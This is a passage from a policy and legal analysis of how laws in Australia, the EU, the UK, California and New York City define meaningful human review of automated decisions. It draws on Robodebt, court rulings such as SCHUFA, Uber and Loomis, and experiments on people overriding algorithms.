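This objection is weaker for Robodebt than for other faults. Carney needed only one case to identify the problem, and if the department had acted on that ruling, the low appeal rate would hardly have mattered. But if a fault costs each person $40, few people would appeal, and an individual file might show nothing unusual. Carney also points out that the tribunal can review only completed decisions. A software step that contributes to a decision, such as the one that determines whether an unemployed person gets a human caseworker, may never come before it.

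### The Ombudsman's study of four agencies

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, checked in 2024 whether agencies had learned from Robodebt. The study covered Comcare, which runs workers' compensation for federal employees; the Department of Home Affairs, which decides on visas and citizenship; the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA); and Services Australia, the successor to Human Services. These four agencies accounted for about 96% of the cases people brought to the old tribunal between July 2023 and May 2024. The Ombudsman examined internal documents and interviewed staff, but did not interview the people who had appealed.

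All four agencies were willing to learn from tribunal decisions, and each had some good practices. Services Australia, for example, introduced a process in 2021 to check how its compliance staff carried out rulings and to report trends to executives. It also built a keyword search for tribunal outcomes, which provides the grouping step that was missing during Robodebt. But the Ombudsman could not tell whether staff discussions of important rulings affected everyday decisions.

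Only Comcare and the NDIA had an agency-wide strategy, and only Comcare consistently tracked and reported all the basic figures in one place, such as how often the tribunal overturned its decisions. At Home Affairs, one division regularly analysed why the tribunal had sent refugee and humanitarian cases back, while some other decision-making teams had little or no contact with tribunal outcomes. Staff at all four agencies said they rarely started test cases, which agencies use to settle unclear points of law. The Australian Taxation Office, by contrast, has helped pay taxpayers' legal costs in such cases since the mid-1990s.

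None of the agencies systematically studied cases that settled before a hearing, although about three-quarters of Comcare and NDIA cases ended in settlement, as did up to 81% of second reviews of Centrelink decisions. A settlement can give a claimant what they wanted within weeks, but it produces no ruling and may leave no record of what was wrong with the original decision. The NDIA told the Ombudsman that applicants often supplied new evidence after appealing. The Ombudsman replied that the NDIA's original decisions or internal reviews might also have been poor. Without recorded reasons, the NDIA could not show which explanation was more common.

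The Ombudsman made three recommendations. Agencies should publish a commitment to learn from tribunal reviews, with concrete steps for doing so. They should train staff to use the new tribunal's powers. And they should report trends, including those in settlements, to senior executives every quarter and use them to set measurable goals for improvement.

These recommendations would help agencies group cases and report them to people with authority. They would not oblige anyone to change a rule or reopen past decisions. An agency's goals also matter. Comcare, the Ombudsman's best example, cut its open tribunal cases from 805 at the end of 2019 to 397 in mid-2023. But its main targets were to finish cases within a year and to succeed in more of them. An agency can meet both targets by settling weak cases early, even if its staff keep making the same mistakes in new cases.

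### The dispute over income apportionment

As the Ombudsman was finishing the study, Social Services announced that it would not follow a new tribunal ruling on income apportionment, another unlawful way of calculating benefit debts. When a payslip covered days in two benefit fortnights and didn't show which days the person had worked, Centrelink spread the wages across both. But the law required it to count wages in the fortnight when the person "first earned, derived or received" them.

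Apportionment's errors were often smaller than Robodebt's because it usually moved wages by days or weeks, whereas Robodebt spread them over months. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for Australia's parliament, gives an example of a false debt of $62.70 over four weeks. But apportionment affected far more people. Social Services estimates that Centrelink had used it since at least 1991 and that it could affect 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people. Klapdor adds that Centrelink probably used it for many Robodebts that did not rely on tax data. Some people who sent in payslips to escape averaging may therefore have had their debts calculated by another unlawful method.

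This time, tribunal decisions helped expose the fault. After questions at a parliamentary hearing in October 2020 and several rulings in early 2021, the departments sought outside legal advice. In December 2020, a change in the law had already ended apportionment for new payments. The public did not learn that the practice had been unlawful until August 2023, when the Ombudsman published a statement.

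The departments then had to work out how to recalculate the old debts. In August 2024 a tribunal ruling cast doubt on the method Social Services had chosen. The department appealed to the Federal Court, but in October it announced that it would review debts according to its own reading of the law, not the tribunal's. In December the president of the new tribunal used the power to report systemic problems to refer the matter to the Council.

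In July 2025 the Full Federal Court sided with the department and rejected the tribunal's interpretation. On 17 June 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed a further appeal by Matthew Chaplin, a youth allowance recipient. The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (2026) explains that officials who can't establish when someone earned their wages must count them in the fortnight when the person received them. The judgment did not make the old practice lawful. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), published after the judgment, still describes apportionment as a method that the legislation did not authorise.

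A reversal can be wrong, so an agency shouldn't automatically change its rules after each one. If the department had adopted the tribunal's reading for every old debt, it would have replaced one legal mistake with another, possibly millions of times. Unlike in Robodebt, the department appealed, and the country's highest court settled the question in public. The remaining objection is that, before the courts had ruled, the department announced it would use its own interpretation.

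The Administrative Review Council responded to that problem in June 2026 with guidance for all federal agencies. Under its *Statement of Position*, an agency that disagrees with a ruling may appeal or ask for a stay, which temporarily suspends the ruling, but may not ignore it. If agencies follow it, the guidance would prevent a repeat of what Human Services did after Carney's decisions.

The government chose not to reopen the old debts. According to an assessment from the Office of Impact Analysis (2025), officials could identify the affected debts only by checking each one by hand, which would take thousands of staff many years. People had fully repaid 97% of the debts, which were 19 years old on average. Klapdor reports that officials could recalculate only a small proportion of the debts in a test sample, though most of those recalculations lowered the debt. The long delay had made past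 decisions much harder to correct.

In December 2025 parliament changed the law to make the apportioned debts valid retrospectively and created a scheme that pays people up to $600 for each affected debt between September 2003 and December 2020. According to TasCOSS's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, the amount depends on the size of the debt, not the size of the error. Someone with the median debt of $330 gets $200 whether Centrelink miscalculated it by $5 or by the whole amount.

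The government has acknowledged a fault that affected millions of people, but it is compensating only those who apply by 29 January 2027, often for debts they repaid long ago. Those who accept a payment give up the right to sue over the debt.

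## How laws define and count human involvement

After Robodebt, Australia tried to make agencies learn from decisions that a tribunal had overturned. Many other laws apply at an earlier stage and define the part a person must play in making the decision.

Some of these laws treat human involvement as a threshold. The person affected by a decision gets extra protection only if nobody took a real part in making it. Green's largest group of policies, the limits on "solely" automated decisions, mostly works like this. Other laws regulate a system whether or not a person takes part in its decisions, and require the organisations that build and use it to ensure human oversight.

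### Why a threshold can reward a nominal reviewer

A hypothetical warehouse company's software uses a machine-learning model to score each worker's productivity. Anyone who scores badly for three weeks gets a dismissal letter. The software wrongly counts approved medical appointments as idle time.

The company is considering three kinds of reviewer. A signer must approve each letter before it goes out, but sees only the worker's name and score and has one minute to decide. A watcher has the worker's full file and 48 hours to cancel a letter, which otherwise goes out automatically. An investigator checks the original records, speaks to the worker and spends half a day deciding whether to dismiss the worker.

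Signing 1,000 letters a year would take about 17 hours. If the dismissals instead counted as fully automated, and one worker in ten used a legal right to have a person reconsider the decision, the half-day reviews would take about 400 hours. A threshold law that accepts any signature therefore gives the company a reason to hire the signer. Workers are then worse off than if the company had admitted that software made the decision, because they can't demand that a person reconsider it.

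Ben Wagner, a researcher then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called such arrangements "quasi-automation" in 2019. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes his warning that rules for purely automated decisions "do not apply if human beings are (rubber-stamping) automated decisions". It also recounts a dispute over an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, in which a lawyer for the company told American labour regulators in 2018 that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said supervisors could override the process. If the power to override were enough to count as human involvement, every dismissal at that warehouse would have qualified, including any that no supervisor had looked at.

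### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

As an exception, an organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

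Under Article 22, human involvement determines whether the prohibition applies and also serves as a safeguard after an automated decision. A company that involves a person before the decision need not provide one afterwards, which is fair only if the earlier reviewer properly examines the case.

European data protection authorities state in their joint guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a computer-generated profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

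Other parts of the GDPR don't depend on this threshold. Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the risks of systematic, extensive automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions about people. Because the article omits the word "solely", the warehouse company would have to assess its scoring software whichever reviewer it chose.

#### The SCHUFA ruling

Sometimes one company produces a score and another makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about its scoring. SCHUFA explained it only in general terms and argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

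The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges were concerned that the applicant would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not then use the GDPR's special right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. Having a bank employee at the end of the process isn't enough by itself to avoid it, because a court also has to consider how much the score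 determined what the employee did.

Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only if the company using it draws "strongly" on it, but the ruling doesn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses 99% of low-scoring applicants almost certainly meets the test. One that refuses 70% after looking at their income and savings might not, and applicants will rarely know a lender's refusal rate. If the warehouse company bought its productivity scores from a vendor but let the investigator reach an independent conclusion, the vendor could argue that the company did not draw strongly on them.

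#### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers from Britain and Portugal tested nominal review more directly when they sued Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious activity but that a specialist risk team investigated before anyone lost an account.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's contested decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff involved had.

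The lower court had accepted Uber's description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff did. Much of Article 22's practical value depends on which of these standards courts apply. A dismissed driver can't see whether someone in another country opened the file or how long they spent on it, but Uber can. If the courts make the company prove that its review was real, it has a reason to keep records and give its staff enough time to review each case.

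The drivers still needed two rounds of litigation to establish this, and the ruling dealt with particular accounts. Someone whose employer makes a nominal review sound meaningful may never reach court.

#### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a larger package of changes to digital law. One change would have let an organisation treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a compromise text circulating among the member states in March dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22.

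The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 remains the law until an agreement takes effect.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the "solely automated" threshold but changed the rules for decisions that meet it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics such as health or performance at work.

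Organisations may now make most kinds of significant decision automatically if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22B keeps stricter limits for decisions that use especially sensitive information, including health data. The warehouse company could come under those limits if its software processed the reasons for workers' medical appointments.

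The British reform probably gives companies less reason to pretend that a person reviews their automated decisions. Under the EU's rules, a company that admits to full automation may have to stop, whereas a British company usually only has to offer safeguards, such as letting people comment on and challenge decisions. But the reform reduces the incentive to pretend by permitting more of the automation that companies might have hidden. Some incentive remains, because handling comments and challenges still costs money.

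Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out one-minute approvals based on a score alone, but a future minister could also use it to declare that a fairly cursory review is enough.

In a report published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. It also recommended a new AI law that would require high-risk systems to be approved before use. These recommendations to the government don't change the current rules.

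### What regulators count as meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has gone into more detail than most. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), gives organisations questions to ask about their reviewers, their technology, the review process and its management. For example, can a reviewer get information that the algorithm doesn't have and correct the data it used?

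One of the AP's examples resembles the imagined warehouse case. An algorithm marks an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another example, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look fraudulent. A person could recognise either mistake quickly if the screen shows more than the algorithm's conclusion. The AP warns that if reviewers are not allowed to decide whether other information is relevant, the decision could still count as solely automated.

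The table compares the main requirements. The EU column refers to the joint guidelines on Article 22. The last column combines the British committee's view with additions suggested by Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity.

| Requirement | EU guidelines | Dutch draft | UK committee and Crick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewer can change the decision | Reviewer can go against the algorithm | Crick adds permission and practical power to act |
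| Competence | Reviewer is competent to change the decision | Organisation trains and supports the reviewer | Reviewer is sufficiently informed |
| Information | All relevant data | Relevant data, including facts the algorithm lacks | Enough to reach an objective view |
| Time | No separate requirement | Organisation considers workload and timing | Crick adds enough time to act |
| Independence | Reviewer has actual influence on the result | Reviewer has room for human judgment | System's output has not simply shaped the view |

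A reviewer's authority is easier to establish on paper than their time or independence, because a company can write it into a job description. Time is easier to measure, but a required minimum doesn't ensure that reviewers use it well. Independence is the hardest to check, because a reviewer who always agrees with the software may have reached the same conclusions separately.

The AP also gives an example of organisational pressure, in which an intermediary handling insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, because insurers save money by paying fewer claims. These reviewers could be competent and well informed and still exercise little judgment of their own.

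All of these tests mainly concern the conditions for a good review, but the EDPS also includes the result. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, which is a much harder standard to meet. In the heart-sound trial, a data protection authority might well have accepted the review by physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer, even though the failing AI made their answers worse.

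The EDPS does not offer its definition as an interpretation of the law. A legal test based only on results would be difficult to apply, because a company would need to know how often its reviewers were right before it could tell which rules it had to follow. Checking whether reviewers have the necessary authority, information and time is more practical, but passing such a check is weak evidence that they catch errors.

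Like Green, the AP warns that careful review doesn't make an unethical decision acceptable. It also points out that people can be biased in ways that an algorithm isn't.

### California's SB 947

With SB 947, California's legislature tried to regulate both whether employers involve a person and how much they rely on software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Employers that rely "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision.

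The employer must then notify the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or the employer can't corroborate it, the employer must not use it for that purpose.

The weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate a result with data the system itself collected or used, instead of personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence. At the warehouse, the signer could compare a low score with the logged idle minutes behind it. The two would match even if the worker had spent those minutes at the dentist, because both come from the same faulty record. A regulator might object that this is no real corroboration, but the company could reasonably argue that the wording allows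 it.

An earlier version of the law was stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis from June 2026, it required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The enacted law does not contain those words. At the warehouse, this difference could determine whether anyone discovers the appointments, because an investigator who talks to workers is much more likely to hear about them than someone comparing two columns on a screen.

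The law also doesn't define "primarily". In *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips pointed out that a predecessor bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, drew no clear line between relying solely and relying primarily on a system. SB 947 keeps both words. The line between relying primarily on a system and relying on it less than that is equally unclear. This second line matters more for avoiding the rules, because an employer that claims to have used the score as one factor among several doesn't have to conduct a corroborating review or notify the employee.

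California partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to employers. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is a strong answer to the difficulty the Uber drivers faced, but the wording is inconsistent with the rest of the law, which refers to disciplinary and *termination* decisions. An employer might therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift when it dismisses someone.

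The odd word seems to be left over from earlier versions of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the legislature removed "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account, from the main provisions and replaced "worker" with "employee". The legislature also replaced a right to the last 12 months of data with a right to a description, and dropped a provision that would have let workers sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead.

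Employers face a civil penalty of $500 per violation, plus any other remedies a court orders. If each unlawful dismissal counts as one violation, the penalties for 300 dismissals would total $150,000. By comparison, a company that violates Article 22 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large Californian employer might find a nominal review cheaper than an investigation, even if the authorities sometimes caught it.

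### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a structural control on automated tools that meet its threshold. Employers that use these tools to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, so it can reveal patterns that would not be visible in any single rejection.

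The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit, even if the score affects thousands of applications.

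This concession is larger than it may look. Suppose a company rates candidates on a software score and a recruiter's opinion, each worth half, and the recruiter rates most candidates similarly. The score will then decide nearly every close case, even though it doesn't have the greater weight. If the score disadvantages one group, the recruiter's opinions won't remove the bias, and no one is required to measure it.

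The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These numbers don't mean that more than 370 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them but decided that the law didn't apply because their recruiters had enough influence. Employers make that judgment themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider can't tell whether an absence is lawful. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

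*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that New York City was making little effort to find violations. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain if they don't know that an employer is using one.

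Neither study shows how many employers deliberately used recruiters to avoid the audit, but the studies do show that such avoidance would be hard to detect. To find out, a city could require employers to register every scoring tool and explain why any tool fell outside the law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A company that uses AI to decide on promotions and dismissals can't remove its system from this category just by having a manager review its decisions.

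Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human in the loop, like the signer at the warehouse, to a gate, and a human on the loop, like the watcher, to a switch. They note that people widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a capable human on the loop.

Neither position ensures that the person has the information or authority to intervene well. Article 14 addresses this with detailed requirements for the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

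Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

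The last item, a form of stop-the-line authority, most clearly distinguishes this list from the tests under Article 22. A warehouse manager who discovers the fault with medical appointments could use this authority to halt all the letters. However, the Act doesn't require the manager to review every dismissal. Article 14 requires individual confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. For those systems, two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

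Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and stop using it. Without these duties, the features that Article 14 requires could go unused.

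The Act is less precise about how well oversight must work. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Technical standards may eventually supply some of this detail. But by October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering providers' quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay in preparing standards was one reason for postponing the rules.

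An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, as reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until the employment requirements apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in dismissals.

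#### The Act's other duties and its own threshold

Oversight is only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the system's life. Article 10 sets requirements for data quality, and Article 15 sets them for accuracy and robustness. After a system is on the market, the provider must collect evidence about its performance and correct, disable or withdraw it if it doesn't comply with the Act. These duties apply to the system as a whole, so a provider can't meet them by citing the deployer's reviewers.

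Human involvement also affects which systems the Act treats as high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk if they don't materially influence decisions. One exemption covers software that looks for deviations in earlier human decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people. The warehouse software profiles workers by evaluating their performance, so it remains high-risk even if a company describes it as software of this kind.

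The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people. A program that dismissed anyone who scanned fewer than 100 parcels an hour could therefore fall outside the Act, though the GDPR would still apply. Such a rule can harm workers as much as a score produced by machine learning, especially if it also counts medical appointments as idle time.

### The warehouse under each law

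The table shows how the laws would probably treat the three designs if the company operated in each place and the AI Act's high-risk rules already applied. A court could disagree, particularly about the watcher.

| Law | Signer | Watcher | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Still solely automated, so generally unlawful | Solely automated where nobody opened the file | Outside Article 22 |
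| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated, so safeguards apply | Safeguards apply where nobody opened the file | Outside these articles |
| California, SB 947 | Unlawful without corroboration | Unlawful where nobody opened the file | Lawful, with a notice if the company relied primarily on the score |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Doesn't cover dismissals | Doesn't cover dismissals | Doesn't cover dismissals |
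| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Covered, and oversight inadequate | Covered, and could comply | Covered, and could comply |

The dismissals by the signer and the watcher are generally unlawful under the GDPR because none of its exceptions fits well. Employers hardly need software to end an employment contract, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer asks.

The watcher is the hardest case. If the watcher reads a file and decides to let the letter go out, a person has considered the dismissal, but it would have happened without that review. Baum and Laux argue that such deliberate inaction has no causal effect on the outcome, though it can be an important part of effective oversight. A court might accept it as meaningful involvement if the company could show that the watcher read the file and often cancelled letters. The company would have little evidence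 of involvement for files that nobody opened.

A company that uses the investigator has fewer obligations under Article 22 and the UK rules, and its workers have fewer rights. If the investigator makes a mistake, the worker can't use these rules to demand another review. That is reasonable if the first review was thorough, and ordinary employment law may also offer an appeal. But a company could describe its signer as an investigator, and a dismissed worker would have no way to tell.

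Local Law 144 would apply if the company used its scores to choose whom to promote. The signer and the watcher would almost certainly trigger the annual audit, while the investigator might not. But the audit doesn't have to compare disabled workers with others, so it could miss the effect of counting medical appointments as idle time.

Suppose the investigator discovers one of those appointments and cancels the dismissal. Under SB 947, the company may not use the inaccurate score against that worker, but it doesn't have to correct the software or check earlier dismissals. Nor do the human involvement provisions of Article 22 and the UK rules require this. Under the AI Act, the company would have to inform the provider and stop using the system if it had reason to think that the fault endangered workers' fundamental rights. This duty could protect other workers if the investigator recognises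 the problem as a software fault and reports it.

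## How a reviewer's presence permits deployment and attracts blame

Even where no statute requires a reviewer, courts and agencies have treated a person's freedom to disagree with an automated system as a reason to allow the system. Critics say this freedom then replaces limits on the system itself. Two American rulings on risk scores in criminal sentencing explain the courts' reasoning in enough detail to test it.

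### The three objections in *Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the better known case, and Green considers its reasoning circular. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

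Loomis first objected that nobody could check whether the scores were accurate, because the company that made COMPAS kept the tool's weights secret. The court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report and could argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. It also required every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to warn judges, among other things, that the weights are secret, that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population.

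The judge's discretion is a weak answer to this objection. If one of the 21 answers is wrong, the defendant can point it out and the judge can discount the score. But a badly chosen weight affects everyone with the same characteristic and doesn't show in the file, so a judge who knows that some scores are wrong can't tell which ones. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". A trial judge is unlikely to find out more than the justices did. They had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, and the court had refused to let its maker file a brief.

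The warnings accompany every score, so they are a structural control, though a limited one. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. But these rules govern how judges use the scores and don't correct any faults in them.

Loomis's second objection was that COMPAS scores people by their group. The state's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. Discretion is more useful here, because a judge can see from the record that there was no violence. The court cited the department's expectation that staff will disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how often they will be right. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied,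 judges disagreed more often than that, and most of them made release decisions less accurate by doing so.

The third objection was that COMPAS takes account of sex. The court relied mainly on a different argument, that men and women reoffend at different rates and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex. But if sentencing people partly by sex is wrong, the judge's discretion is little help, because the judge can't see how much sex contributed to the score.

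The court accepted the trial judge's assurance that the scores had not changed the sentence, and Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Wisconsin urged the US Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined it in 2017. The state's *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017) similarly distinguished between considering a risk assessment and basing a sentence on it.

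This distinction assumes that judges know how much a score influenced them. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it before forming their own. Loomis's judge also had the scores before passing sentence. This doesn't show that the scores changed the sentence, but it makes the judge's later assurance less convincing.

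The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, welcomed the ruling. It announced in its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the tool's use in sentencing, but also quoted the condition that judges observe the court's limits.

### *Malenchik* and Allegheny County

The Indiana Supreme Court had approved risk scores six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), but discretion played a smaller part in its reasoning. Malenchik had been sentenced to six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. The sentencing judge mentioned his high scores on two assessments, for reoffending risk and substance dependence. Malenchik objected, among other things, that such tools were unreliable and discriminatory.

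The *Malenchik* court answered the first objection by citing research that it thought showed the tools were reliable enough. It answered the second by noting that state law already required sentencing reports to cover a defendant's family situation, education and economic status. It left trial judges to decide how much weight to give a score. *Malenchik* is weaker evidence than *Loomis* that courts accept a judge's discretion in place of a sound tool, because the court believed the tools were sound.

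The reoffending assessment, the LSI-R, depends partly on a probation officer's opinions, such as whether an offender has "some room for improvement". The court recognised that a judge might disagree with the officer, but did not address the possibility that an officer rates everyone harshly. A judge can use discretion to correct one harsh rating if other evidence contradicts it, but is less likely to notice the pattern. Someone would have to compare many of the officer's assessments to find it.

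In *J.S. v. State* (2010), which the Indiana Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Malenchik*, a defendant complained that the judge had not treated a relatively low score as a reason for leniency. The court found no error in the judge's decision to disregard the score, according to a digest from the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010). Judges who can protect a defendant by disregarding an inflated score can therefore also disregard an accurate score that would have helped.

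Allegheny County made a stronger claim for its child-welfare tool. According to Green, its human services department said in 2019 that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues' evaluation only partly supports this, since workers corrected many wrong scores but still investigated most of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as highest risk. The workers' use of discretion showed that the software didn't decide everything, but the county would have had to measure the remaining harm to show that it was small.

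### Whether the power to adjust makes people accept an algorithm

Courts and agencies might approve a system for many reasons, so the effect of override is hard to isolate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, isolated it with individual users. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, with details such as family income group and favourite subject, and earned more for accurate predictions.

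Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two differed by no more than two percentiles on any profile. They randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimates unchanged and 184 to a group that could adjust them freely. The researchers gave the second group estimates from the source they hadn't chosen in 40% of cases, and found that people were no better at correcting a source they preferred.

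| | Estimates fixed | Estimates adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | About 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Average confidence in own predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Being able to adjust the algorithm's estimates made people more willing to use it and more confident, but slightly less accurate. They adjusted the worst estimates less often than the others (60% of the time compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts.

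Sele and Chugunova's conclusion that people failed to act as an emergency brake is a little harsh, because participants had no information that the model lacked and got no feedback. An estimate could be far off just because a student had done unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, which nobody could have foreseen. An officer looking at two identical wage entries has a much better chance of catching an error.

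Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a larger effect on uptake. Their study followed up an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people chose between a model and their own unaided judgment. In the 2025 study, 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74% did. Showing people how the model worked made no clear difference to their choice.

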